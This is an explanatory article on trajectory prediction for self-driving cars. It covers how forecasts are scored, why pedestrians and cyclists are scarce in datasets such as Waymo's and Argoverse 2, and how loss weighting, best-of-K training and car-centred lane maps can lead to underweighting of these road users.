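# Prediction errors for pedestrians, cyclists and cars in autonomous driving

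## What does a motion prediction model do in a self-driving car?

Motion prediction, or trajectory prediction, means forecasting the positions of other road users over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because a gap that is empty now may have a bicycle in it four seconds later. The car's planner uses them to choose its path and speed. Most prediction models learn from recordings of real traffic, in which cars far outnumber all other road users.

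Engineers usually sort road users into vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians, cyclists and people on scooters are vulnerable road users, meaning people in traffic with no vehicle body around them. A model can forecast one class well and another badly. A bad forecast does not necessarily hurt anyone, because the planner may leave enough room to allow for the error, or the road user may be nowhere near the car's path.

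### From the sensors to a plan

Suppose a self-driving car is about to turn right at a junction, and a cyclist is riding ahead of it near the kerb. The car detects the cyclist with several sensors. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a blog post by the robotaxi company Waymo, lidar (laser ranging) captures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and colours, and radar tracks speed, even through heavy rain or fog.

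Software then turns the sensor readings into a track, a record of where the cyclist has been. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and describes how its tracks were built. A detector proposed a box around each object in every lidar frame, a tracker linked the boxes from frame to frame, and a further network refined the boxes using the whole track. Ettinger and colleagues did this offline, with plenty of computing power and with later frames that a car in traffic would not yet have. When they tried a baseline detector like those used onboard, its boxes were clearly further from their true positions. Scores on this dataset therefore come from cleaner tracks than a moving car would have.

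The track also carries a class label, in this case "cyclist", which the prediction model takes as an input, so a wrong label can make the forecast less accurate. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current model that takes in each road user's past positions, speeds, headings, box sizes and class, together with a map. On Waymo's benchmark, the history covers one second at ten samples per second, and the map includes lane centres, road edges and crosswalks. One network, the encoder, condenses all this into a numerical description of the scene. A second network, the decoder, uses that description to produce K possible futures, typically six. Each is a path over the next eight seconds with a confidence score.

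For the cyclist, the model might return "straight on" at 0.6, "turns right" at 0.3 and "swings out around a parked van" at 0.2. These scores are allowed to add up to more than one because Zhou and colleagues regard the ranking as sufficient for planning. Since "straight on" ranks highest, the planner should make the car brake and let the cyclist clear the junction before turning. Zhou and colleagues also note that many industrial systems limit the planner to three paths. In those systems, the planner cannot use a correct forecast that is ranked fourth.

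### Systems that learn to drive end to end

Not every driving system has a separate prediction model. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that learn the whole mapping from sensor data to driving. The motive for these systems is that separate modules often work poorly together. A detector can score well on a measure that has little to do with planning, and a prediction model can produce forecasts that the planner cannot use.

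In the narrowest sense, "end to end" means that one network maps camera images straight to steering. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, which takes an image, some measurements and a high-level command and outputs an action, with no step that forecasts other road users' paths. Guan and colleagues point out that many influential systems work differently. UniAD, from 2023, still detects, tracks and forecasts, but its designers organised those steps around the final plan. Some systems forecast only during training, because doing so improves what the network learns, while others keep the forecast as a visible output when the car is driving.

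If a system's forecasts are visible, an engineer can check how well it handles cyclists by comparing the forecasts with what the cyclists did. Otherwise, the engineer can judge only the car's own driving. Guan and colleagues warn that failures in a unified system can be harder to debug than failures in a modular one.

Waymo's design lies in between. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals flow through the whole model end to end, but the model still produces explicit objects and road-map elements. Its World Decoder predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the car itself, which a separate onboard layer checks. According to the 2026 post, the industry once used one module to detect pedestrians and another to track cars, and Waymo has since consolidated such modules into fewer, larger models, though not into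 a single "black box". Neither post gives prediction errors by class, so outsiders have to rely mostly on research models and public datasets.

### How researchers score a forecast

To score a model, researchers run it on recorded traffic and compare its paths with what happened next. Write $s_t$ for the true position at time step $t$, and $\hat s_t^{\,k}$ for the position on the $k$-th predicted path. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the rules page of a public competition, defines the two distance measures as follows:

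$$\text{minADE}=\min_{k}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t-\hat s_t^{\,k}\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_{k}\,\lVert s_T-\hat s_T^{\,k}\rVert$$

minADE is the average distance in metres between the true path and the closest of the K predicted paths, and minFDE is the distance at the final moment. Neither metric measures the error of the other K − 1 paths.

In a simple example, a pedestrian half a metre from the kerb walks straight out into the road at 1 metre per second. The model returns two paths. On path A, with confidence 0.7, the pedestrian stops at the kerb. On path B, with confidence 0.3, the pedestrian crosses but drifts a little to the left. Positions are in metres (forward, left) from the starting point.

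| Time | True position | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 m | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 m |
| 2 s | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 m | (2, 0.4) | 0.4 m |
| 3 s | (3, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 2.5 m | (3, 0.6) | 0.6 m |

Path A is off by (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 3 = 1.5 m on average, and path B by (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.4 m. The minADE is the smaller of these averages, 0.4 m. The final errors are 2.5 m and 0.6 m, so the minFDE is 0.6 m.

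The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the K paths ends close enough to the truth:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{cases in which no path } k \text{ has } |d_{\text{lon}}^{k}|<\gamma(v)\,\lambda_{\text{lon}} \text{ and } |d_{\text{lat}}^{k}|<\gamma(v)\,\lambda_{\text{lat}}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Here $d_{\text{lon}}$ and $d_{\text{lat}}$ are the errors along and across the road user's direction of travel. On Waymo's benchmark the limits $\lambda_{\text{lon}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{lat}}$ are 2 m and 1 m at three seconds, 3.6 m and 1.8 m at five, and 6 m and 3 m at eight. The factor $\gamma(v)$ is 0.5 for initial speeds below 1.4 m/s and 1 for those above 11 m/s, and it rises linearly in between.

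The pedestrian walks at 1 m/s, so the limits at three seconds shrink to 1 m lengthways and 0.5 m sideways. Path A ends 2.5 m short and path B ends 0.6 m to the side. Both are outside the limits, so the miss rate for this one case is 100%. *Argoverse 2* (2023), the paper on another large dataset, uses a fixed limit of 2 m in any direction. Path B is within that limit, so the same forecast has a miss rate of zero.

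The speed factor also complicates comparisons between classes, because a 10% miss rate for pedestrians and a 10% miss rate for cars correspond to different amounts of error. At three seconds, a cyclist doing 5 m/s gets about 0.69 m of sideways tolerance and a car doing 12 m/s gets 1 m. Ettinger and colleagues chose this scaling to avoid penalising fast road users too heavily.

None of these three measures uses the confidences. Mean average precision, or mAP, does. It sorts all predicted paths by confidence and goes down the list, counting a path as correct if it falls within the miss limits. Precision $P_n$ is the share of correct paths among the first $n$, and recall $R_n$ is the share of cases with a correct path so far. The average precision for one group of cases is then

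$$\text{AP}=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})\,\max_{m\ge n}P_m$$

and mAP is the mean of AP over eight shapes of true path, such as straight, left turn, U-turn and stationary. Suppose path B had ended only 0.4 m to the side, within the limit. It would still rank second, behind a wrong path. Precision would be 0 after path A and 1/2 after path B, where recall reaches 1, and AP would be 0.5. Swap the two confidences and AP rises to 1, while minADE stays where it was. Ettinger and colleagues saw a related effect when they let a model make more and more predictions per road user: minADE kept improving, but mAP peaked at three paths for the shorter horizons and six for the eight-second one. (Waymo now ranks competition entries by "soft" mAP, which does not penalise a second correct path for the same road user.)

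The overlap rate looks only at the most confident path:

$$\text{overlap rate}=\frac{\text{cases in which the top path's box touches another object's box at some } t\le T}{\text{all cases}}$$

It catches implausible forecasts, such as a pedestrian walking through a parked car. It is not a crash rate for the self-driving car.

### Metres and danger

A table of minADE values shows how large prediction errors are in metres, but not how dangerous they are. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the low minADE of 0.4 m comes from path B, which the model ranked second. A planner that acted on path A alone would keep going, and after three seconds the pedestrian would be 2.5 m into the road. By contrast, a forecast could place a car driving away on the far side of the street ten metres behind its true position, and the right plan might not change.

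An error averaged over everyone in view can hide a serious error about the one person who matters to the car's decision. In their review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025) warn that models can reach low minADE and minFDE without producing forecasts relevant to a decision. *Not All Agents Matter* (2026) starts from the observation that a small subset of safety-critical road users typically dominates real driving decisions.

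### Separate and joint prediction

The forecasts described so far are separate predictions (called "marginal" in the literature), one for each road user. The model may take neighbouring road users into account, but it does not specify which of the cyclist's possible futures goes with which of the car's. Joint prediction does specify this, because each of its K forecasts describes one future for several road users together.

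A model can forecast each road user's motion separately and combine the forecasts afterwards, but six paths for each of eight road users give 6⁸ combinations, about 1.7 million, and many of them contain collisions. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by having the model predict whole joint futures directly, each with a single confidence value. According to Finet and colleagues, separate prediction scales better, but joint prediction keeps the scene consistent.

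The score changes too. For a group of M road users, Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, the rules page for the joint task, gives

$$\text{joint minADE}=\min_{k}\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_{j,t}-\hat s_{j,t}^{\,k}\rVert$$

Joint scoring sums the errors over all road users before taking the minimum over the predicted futures, so a single forecast has to fit everybody. Suppose a model predicts two futures. In the first, a cyclist rides on and a turning car waits. In the second, the cyclist brakes and the car turns. If the cyclist actually brakes and the car also waits, separate scoring takes the car from the first future and the cyclist from the second, and gives almost no error, although the model never predicted that combination. Joint scoring counts the error because it has to use the same future for both.

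There is some direct evidence that training for the joint task helps. Ettinger and colleagues trained the same simple network with and without joint training and tested both versions on pairs of interacting road users. For vehicles, joint training cut the average error over eight seconds from 4.16 m to 3.81 m but made no difference over three seconds.

In joint results, Waymo classifies each pair of road users by the rarer class, so a pair with a car and a cyclist counts as "cyclist". The cyclist figure therefore includes errors in predicting cars.

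### Four ways to underweight a class

Underweighting a class means giving it less influence than its importance to safety warrants. This can happen in the reported score, the model's design, the training loss or the data, and fixing the problem in one of these may not help with the others.

How a score averages errors affects how much mistakes on cyclists count. In a hypothetical test set of 950 cars and 50 cyclists, the miss rate for cars is 10%. If the miss rate for cyclists doubles from 20% to 40%, the pooled rate rises only from 10.5% to 11.5%, while the plain mean of the two classes rises from 15% to 25%. Waymo averages over the classes, so vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists each count for a third. These equal weights are a convention, not an estimate of injury risk. The main table of baseline results in *Argoverse 2* covers only vehicles, buses and motorcyclists, so pedestrians and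 cyclists have no influence on it.

The effect of a model's design is harder to measure. Many maps for prediction are built around a lane graph, a set of lane segments with links for the legal moves between them. The graph is a good guide to where a car will go. Bicycles keep to lanes less strictly and can change direction suddenly, much as pedestrians do, so a model that relies heavily on lanes could mispredict their paths no matter how many cyclists were in its training data. *Great GATsBi* (2025), a paper on forecasting bicycle paths, notes that most of the literature deals with pedestrians and motor vehicles instead.

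The training loss is the number that training tries to make small. If it is a plain average over N examples, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$, then

$$L=\sum_{c}\frac{N_c}{N}\,\bar L_c$$

where $\bar L_c$ is the average loss within the class. A class with 2% of the examples gets 2% of the weight. Engineers can change that without recording a single extra bicycle, by multiplying the class's term by a larger factor. The loss that Zhou and colleagues write out has adjustable weights for confidence and for ranking, but none for road-user class.

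However, giving recorded examples more weight in training does not add variety. If a dataset has fifty cyclists and none of them swerved around an opening car door, the model has no example of that behaviour, whatever weight the fifty are given. In the Waymo dataset, every scene has a vehicle but only 16% have a cyclist. It is difficult to distinguish the effect of this scarcity from other causes of error. *QML for Argoverse 2 Motion Forecasting Challenge* (2022) describes a competition entry with relatively poor results on cyclists and buses. It suggests both too few training samples and different behaviour as reasons, but its error table does not show how much each contributed.

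## How many pedestrians and cyclists are in the training data?

Most public datasets for motion prediction have far more cars than pedestrians, and very few cyclists. In the test set of Argoverse 2, about 6% of the road users that a model has to predict are pedestrians, and under 2% ride a bicycle or motorcycle. Datasets from Delft and Shenzhen have mostly vulnerable road users, but they are far smaller. These shares depend on where the recording took place and which scenes and tracks researchers kept, so they don't reliably reflect the mix of road users on the street.

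### Scenes and individuals

In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, 16% of scenes include a cyclist, but cyclists are a much smaller share of the road users. A single cyclist is enough for a scene to count, and Ettinger and colleagues found more than 32 road users in 46% of scenes. If 100 scenes had 40 road users each, and 16 of those scenes had one cyclist, cyclists would make up 16 of 4,000 road users, or 0.4%.

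Pedestrians appear in 57% of the scenes, and 20% have four or more. On the standard validation set, however, a model only has to predict up to eight listed road users per scene. The list includes a pedestrian in 33.5% of scenes and a cyclist in 10.4%, and only 4.9% of scenes require predictions for all three classes. The drop from 57% to 33.5% is a little odd, because the selection rule is to include at least two road users of each type where available. Ettinger and colleagues do not explain the drop, but perhaps many of the pedestrians were out of view at the moment of prediction.

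Waymo also has an interactive validation set for joint prediction, with one pair of road users per scene. Of these pairs, 77.5% are two vehicles, 14.9% are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% are a vehicle and a cyclist. About 89% of the individual road users are therefore vehicles, 7% are pedestrians and 4% are cyclists. Because every pair includes a vehicle, the set doesn't test how well models predict interactions between cyclists and pedestrians.

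Ettinger and colleagues report 7.64 million tracks in the whole dataset but do not split them by class. Neither of the two later sources that appear to give a split by class does so. A table in the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists 487k, 44k and 44k next to the words "vehicles", "cyclists" and "pedestrian", but these are almost certainly the sizes of the training, validation and test sets. Waymo cut seven overlapping windows from each training scene and three from each of the others, which gives similar figures of roughly 510,000, 47,000 and 47,000.

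Wang, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2024) report in *DAVE*, a video dataset from India, that vulnerable road users make up 23% of the labelled instances in Waymo's data, or 1.8 million of 7.8 million. This figure combines pedestrians with cyclists. It is unclear what counts as an instance. If it is a box in a single frame, 7.8 million is far too low a total for Waymo's motion dataset, whose tracks average seven seconds at ten boxes per second and so contain over 500 million boxes.

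There is better evidence that cyclists are the rarest class, at least in Waymo's related perception dataset. *PTTR* (2021), a paper on tracking objects in lidar data, took vehicles from 10% of that dataset's recordings, pedestrians from 20%, and cyclists from all of them to get a more even mix of classes.

### Benchmarks that scored only vehicles

For several years, some of the best-known benchmarks did not score predictions for pedestrians or cyclists. *Argoverse* (2019) introduced a forecasting dataset of 324,557 five-second sequences, each with one "focal" vehicle for the model to predict. Pedestrians and bicycles appeared only as context that might help to predict the vehicle's path. nuScenes, another widely used dataset, had labels for 23 types of object, but its prediction task covered only vehicles.

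Lyft's 2020 dataset and Waymo's 2021 dataset both required predictions for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Some researchers later removed pedestrians and cyclists. For example, the first version of *Nocturne* (2022), a driving simulator built on Waymo's recordings, left them out because its developers considered their movement hard to model properly.

Argoverse 2 raised the number of scored classes from one to five: vehicles, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. Its developers wanted to measure accuracy on road users that earlier datasets had left out, and they gave rare classes extra weight when choosing scenarios. The dataset still contains mostly vehicles. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) counted 22,932 vehicles (including buses), 1,589 pedestrians and 463 two-wheelers among the focal road users in the 24,984 test scenarios, as reported in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction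 under Reduced Observation Frequency*.

The two-wheelers include motorcyclists, so the share of cyclists must be below 1.9%. A smaller baseline test in *Argoverse 2* separates the two, with 87 cyclists (0.9%) and 39 motorcyclists among 9,955 road users. The developers split the scenarios at random, so the training set should have about the same mix. That would mean about 1,800 focal cyclists in the 200,000 training scenarios.

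*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) gives an example of a pooled score that understates progress on the rare classes. The paper uses traffic rules to adjust the confidences of existing prediction models, and measures error with a score that combines distance and confidence. For one model, DeMo, the method lowered this score by 0.004 on average over all test cases, but by 0.015, nearly four times as much, when each class counted equally.

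### Datasets with more pedestrians and cyclists

Boekema, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Class Trajectory Prediction in Urban Traffic Using the View-of-Delft Prediction Dataset*, use recordings from a car in the old centre of Delft, where narrow streets and bridges bring cars close to other road users. The dataset has 934 pedestrians, 569 vehicles and 347 cyclists to predict. About one in five is a cyclist, compared with about one in a hundred in Argoverse 2, although Argoverse 2 probably has several times as many cyclists because it is much larger. The paper also reports a clear domain gap, meaning a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data, between nuScenes and Delft.

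Other datasets come from overhead cameras. *Trajectory prediction for heterogeneous agents* (2025) uses seven scenes from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows a university campus. Pedestrians make up 64.6% of the samples, cyclists 34.3% and cars 1.1%. The inD dataset, which covers four German intersections, is less skewed toward pedestrians. Finet and colleagues list 2,900 pedestrians in it, about a fifth of the 13,599 road users that another paper reports.

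The other paper, *VRUD* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), describes four hours of rush-hour traffic filmed by drone at two irregular junctions in an "urban village" in Shenzhen, a dense neighbourhood with little traffic supervision. Pedestrians account for 51% of the trajectories, motorcycles for 27%, and bicycles and tricycles together for only 7%. The paper gives the total share of vulnerable road users as "nearly 85%" in one place and "about 87%" in another. VRUD therefore has many vulnerable road users but may not have many cyclists.

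Datasets also define vulnerable road users differently. In DAVE, they make up 41% of instances, but the category includes animals and motorised tricycles. *The IMPTC Dataset* (2023) is more detailed than most, tracking e-scooter riders, strollers and wheelchair users separately.

| Dataset | Where the recordings come from | What the percentages count | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
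| Argoverse 1 | Cars in Miami and Pittsburgh | Road users to predict | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| nuScenes prediction task | Cars in two cities | Road users to predict | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset, standard validation set | Cars in six US cities | Scenes that require predicting the class | – | 33.5% | 10.4% |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset, interactive validation set | Cars in six US cities | Road users in the pairs | 89% | 7% | 4% |
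| Argoverse 2, test set | Cars in six US cities | Focal road users | 92% | 6% | 2% (with motorcyclists) |
| View-of-Delft Prediction | A car in Delft | Road users to predict | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Stanford Drone Dataset, seven scenes | Overhead cameras on a campus | Samples | 1% | 65% | 34% |
| VRUD | A drone in Shenzhen | Trajectories | about 15% | 51% | at most 7% (with tricycles); motorcycles 27% |

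### How the data come to look this way

The number of pedestrians and cyclists in a dataset depends most obviously on where the recording cars drove. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) adds labels for road users' actions to Waymo footage from four US cities and compares it with ROAD, an earlier dataset from a single British city. ROAD-Waymo has on average eight times as many annotations and thirty times as many cars, but fewer cyclists. Cities in the same country differ too. According to *Argoverse 2*, motorcycles and mopeds are fifteen times as common in Miami as in Detroit.

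More hours of driving do not necessarily add many pedestrians or cyclists. *One Thousand and One Hours* (2020) introduced the Lyft dataset, which has nearly twice as many hours as Waymo's but covers only about 10 km of road, compared with Waymo's 1,750 km. If few cyclists use those 10 km, more driving there will mostly record more cars.

Researchers then search the recordings for interesting scenes, since most driving is uneventful. For the first Argoverse dataset, they searched 1,006 hours of driving and found vehicles doing something interesting in 320 of those hours. Waymo's team searched a much larger collection for events such as merges, lane changes and unprotected turns, and for encounters between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. This search probably makes cyclists more common in the dataset than in ordinary driving.

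Argoverse 2 scored each track on the type of road user, its motion, the complexity of the map around it, the other road users nearby, and its relation to the self-driving car. The highest-scoring track in a scenario became the focal track. Rare classes got extra points, but so did sharp turns, hard braking and lane changes. Pedestrians do not change lanes and seldom brake hard, so parts of this system probably favoured vehicles.

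Models are scored on only some of the tracks, which narrows the data further. In *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022) found that Waymo's competition required predictions for only about 7% of the tracks in the dataset. Waymo selects these tracks for interesting behaviour and a balance of types. This favours road users who turn or change speed, so someone walking steadily along the pavement is less likely to be included.

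This selection can lead a model to learn unusual cases at the expense of ordinary riding. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues compared MotionCNN, a competition entry trained only on the selected tracks, with a rule that everyone keeps moving at their current velocity. For cyclists on the selected tracks, MotionCNN had an average error of 1.25 m and the rule 1.63 m. On all the other tracks, MotionCNN did worse than the rule, at 1.18 m against 1.07 m, even though it was allowed six guesses and the rule only one.

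Other filters remove incomplete tracks. In Argoverse 2, the focal road user must be visible for all eleven seconds, five before the prediction and six after. A child who steps out from behind a parked van one second before the prediction therefore cannot be the focal road user, even though a good forecast matters a lot in this case. The Delft dataset also requires a complete track, but only from half a second before the prediction to three seconds after. Boekema and colleagues also left out parked vehicles and bicycles without riders. Since Delft's streets have many parked cars, this raises the share of pedestrians and cyclists among the road users to predict.

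Some people are missing from the data because the sensors did not detect them well enough. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) contrasts Waymo's data with trajectories filmed from the air, and notes that Waymo's scenes contain only what the car's own sensors detected within range. When something blocks the view, the track has a gap or starts late. Lidar also returns fewer points from small or distant objects, and researchers may discard objects with too few points. The cut-off for *PTTR* was ten. Because pedestrians are much smaller than cars, such a cut-off will tend to remove them at distances where cars are still kept.

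A drone avoids most of these blocked views, but it can lose people too. Wang and colleagues, the VRUD team, say that an earlier drone dataset from Munich was filmed from too high up to tell pedestrians in a crowd apart. They flew their own drone at 80 m and adjusted the tracking software so it wouldn't lose small targets. The tracks are more complete than those recorded from a car would be, which makes them good for studying behaviour but less like the input a prediction model gets on the road.

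### Companies' own data

Companies train on far more data than they release, and mostly do not publish the mix of road users in it. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on an internal Waymo dataset of 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, about 780 times as much as in the public Waymo dataset. Waymo filtered the recordings for scenes that were "valid, interesting and diverse", which the paper says include complex encounters with pedestrians and cyclists.

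Their summary of the dataset lists 373 billion "agents" but does not divide them by class. That is more than 6,000 for every 30-second recording, too many to be separate road users, so the total presumably counts the same ones many times. The models in the study predict eight road users at a time, one of which can be the self-driving car itself, so the mix of classes among those eight would be more informative than the mix among all 373 billion.

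The size of Waymo's internal dataset makes a shortage of cyclists less likely. Even if cyclists were ten times rarer per hour in the internal recordings than in the public ones, Waymo would still have 78 times as many to train on as the public data has. Vehicles could still dominate the training loss if it is a plain average.

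## Why can a class with few examples be predicted badly?

Most motion prediction models use the same weights for every class, and training adjusts those weights to lower an average error. If only 2% of the examples are cyclists, errors on cyclists have little effect on that average. The model also gets few examples of the unusual things cyclists do. In addition, it often relies on a map that describes where cars may go. However, pedestrians and cyclists may be harder to predict than cars no matter how many are in the data, and the evidence so far does not cleanly separate this difficulty from the effect of rarity.

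### A class's share of the loss

With a plain average over examples, the training loss is $\sum_c p_c\,\bar L_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of the examples in class $c$ and $\bar L_c$ is the average loss within it. Training changes the weights $\theta$ in small steps:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_c p_c\,\nabla\bar L_c(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla\bar L_c$ is the direction in which the loss for class $c$ rises fastest. Each class's gradient is weighted by its share of the examples. Training on vehicles also improves predictions for cyclists when the two gradients point the same way, but when they conflict, the update mostly reduces the loss for vehicles, which have more examples.

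Suppose the loss is the error in metres, and 90% of the examples are vehicles, 8% pedestrians and 2% cyclists. These shares are invented but close to those in Argoverse 2. The errors are rounded from Zhou and colleagues' results on Waymo's benchmark.

| Class | Share of examples | Average error | Share × error | Share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | 90% | 0.68 m | 0.612 | 94% |
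| Pedestrians | 8% | 0.34 m | 0.027 | 4% |
| Cyclists | 2% | 0.69 m | 0.014 | 2% |

A change to the weights that cuts the vehicle error by 1% lowers the vehicle term by about 0.006. If the same change makes the forecasts for cyclists worse, the total loss still falls unless the cyclist error rises by more than 44%, from 0.69 m to almost 1 m. For pedestrians, the break-even point is a rise of 22.5%.

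Pedestrians have 8% of the examples but only 4% of the loss, because their errors are half as large in metres. That is mostly because they move slowly. *Argoverse 2* warns that low pedestrian errors do not mean the problem is solved, since a small error about a pedestrian can matter more than a larger one about a car. *I Can't Believe It's Not Scene Flow!* (2024), a paper on estimating current motion from lidar, gives a good example. An error of 0.5 m/s is about 2.5% of the speed of a car doing 20 m/s, but it is the whole speed of a pedestrian moving at 0.5 m/s. (In that task pedestrians are common, yet they account for under 1% of the lidar points because they are small, so an average over points gives them very little weight.)

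The gap in metres between vehicle and pedestrian errors widens as forecasts get longer. *SceneMiner* (2026) describes a model for finding particular scenes in driving recordings, which includes a simple forecasting component. The component's pedestrian error grew roughly in proportion to forecast length, while its vehicle error grew faster, so vehicles accounted for most of the total error.

A class with a small share of the loss can still be predicted well. If a model is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss for every class at once, the model weights that do so also minimise the total loss, whatever the shares are. The class label is usually an input, so the model could in principle learn separate rules for cyclists. Loss shares should therefore matter most when the model is small or training stops early. But a larger model does not necessarily make up for missing examples, because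 it could fit every cyclist in the training data perfectly and still mispredict a new one.

### Losses with a learned scale

Many current models do not train on plain metres. The model that Zhou and colleagues describe uses a Laplace likelihood, which means that it also predicts how large its own error is likely to be. For one coordinate, with true value $y$, prediction $\hat y$ and predicted scale $b$, the loss is

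$$\ell=\frac{|y-\hat y|}{b}+\log(2b)$$

Increasing $b$ lowers the first term but raises the second. The average loss is smallest when $b$ equals the expected error, and it is then $1+\log(2b)$. Cutting a class's expected error by 1% lowers that average loss by about 0.01, whether the error was 30 cm or 3 m.

With a well-learned scale, each class counts in proportion to its share of the examples (90% vehicles, 8% pedestrians and 2% cyclists), regardless of its errors in metres. In the illustration, a 1% cut in the vehicle error would then offset only a 12% rise in the pedestrian error, instead of 22.5%. Cyclists don't benefit, because their errors in metres were already about as large as those of vehicles.

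A Gaussian likelihood has a similar effect. In *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that its gradient divides each error by the predicted variance. They also note that developers often fix the variance for simplicity, in which case errors that are larger in metres again count for more. *Recall to Predict* (2026) describes a model that learns the Gaussian scale but adds a separate penalty for velocity errors, so fast road users may still count for more.

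The Waymo models that Baniodeh and colleagues trained choose each movement from a fixed list of small steps. The loss depends only on the probability they gave to the correct step, not on an error in metres. Each class's weight in the loss is still its share of the examples, unless the developers change it.

### Training only the closest path

Each recording shows only one future. If training moved all K predicted paths towards it, they would tend to become nearly identical. Developers therefore usually correct only the path closest to the truth, which is known as best-of-K or winner-take-all training. In the version that Wu and colleagues analyse, the loss for one example is

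$$\ell=-\log \hat p_{k^*}-\log \mathcal N\!\left(y\mid\hat y_{k^*},\Sigma_{k^*}\right),\qquad k^*=\arg\min_k\lVert\hat y_k-y\rVert$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the confidence in path $k$ and $\mathcal N$ is a Gaussian centred on that path. The other K − 1 paths get no correction to their positions.

Wu and colleagues show that this works much like k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data points into K groups. Each path settles at the average of the examples closest to it, so several paths can cover one common manoeuvre and none cover a rare one.

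In an invented example, 100 cyclists look identical to the model up to the moment of prediction. Then 49 ride straight on and end up 20 m ahead, another 49 do the same a little faster and end up 26 m ahead, and the last two swerve and end up 20 m ahead and 8 m to the side. The model predicts two paths, and its loss is the squared error.

The model could use one path for riding straight on, ending at 23 m, and the other for the swerve. The straight path would then miss each of the 98 straight riders by 3 m, for a total squared error of 98 × 9 = 882. If the model instead used both paths for riding straight on, one slow and one fast, the total would be about 123, almost all of it from the two cyclists who swerved. Training favours this second arrangement, in which the only effect of the swerves is to shift the slower path about 30 cm sideways. If 20 of the cyclists had swerved and the rest had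 split evenly between the two speeds, giving the swerve its own path would have produced the lower total, 720 against 853.

Wu and colleagues tested models that first predict 64 paths and then narrow them down to five. For one of them, Wayformer, keeping the five most confident paths gave a minADE of 4.14 m on Waymo's data, while merging nearby paths into five gave 2.03 m. This fits their explanation that training had split common manoeuvres among many paths, each with a small part of the confidence. But merging also raised the miss rate from 69.5% to 75.7%. They did not report results by class or manoeuvre, so it is only an inference that rare manoeuvres are affected most.

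For a rare class, best-of-K training divides a small number of examples even further. Spread over 64 paths, the roughly 1,800 focal cyclists in Argoverse 2's training set come to 28 per path on average, and fewer for the unusual paths. (The paths share most of the network's weights, so each one also benefits indirectly from the other examples.)

Zhou and colleagues relax the rule by correcting the first path in the model's sequence that comes close enough to the truth, even if a later one is closer. This lowered the miss rate on Waymo's data from 15.0% to 14.6% but raised minADE from 0.556 m to 0.570 m. Both changes are small on average, but the effect on rare manoeuvres could be larger.

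Rare manoeuvres are a problem within every class. In the dataset used in *Action Sequence Predictions of Vehicles in Urban Environments* (2020), 80% of the trajectories followed the lane, and the paper says this share can reach 99% elsewhere. *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in ETH-UCY, a pedestrian dataset where a straight-line forecast works well in most cases.

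Makansi and colleagues found that the hard cases were scattered among similar easy ones in a trained network's internal representation. In one example, the network made nearly the same forecast for a hard case as for the easy ones near it, and did not account for the pedestrian following a group. When the network was trained on the hard cases more often, it overfitted, meaning that it fitted those examples without improving on new ones. A more even mix of classes would not have helped, because everyone in ETH-UCY is a pedestrian.

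### Maps made for cars

A lane graph can also cause prediction errors. Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) studied a model called PGP in *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data*. PGP had done best in an earlier comparison on the Delft data but was comparatively poor at predicting vulnerable road users. Its lane graph has the usual links for legal moves, plus links between stretches of lane that are close together. To make a forecast, PGP picks a route through the graph step by step, and a second network turns the route into a smooth path.

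For a car, the lane graph usefully narrows down the options. On a one-way street, for example, the links for legal moves all lead in the same direction. But a cyclist may ride the other way, and then no legal route in the graph matches their path. Someone walking across a square is not on a lane. PGP receives the class label, but it uses the same graph for every class.

The graph does not rule out these forecasts, because the second network does not have to follow the chosen route. It can still predict a car reversing up a one-way street, or presumably a cyclist riding up it. Lanes also give information about how people who do not use them behave. Most pedestrians in the Delft training data walked roughly parallel to the nearest lane or stood still, and a minority crossed.

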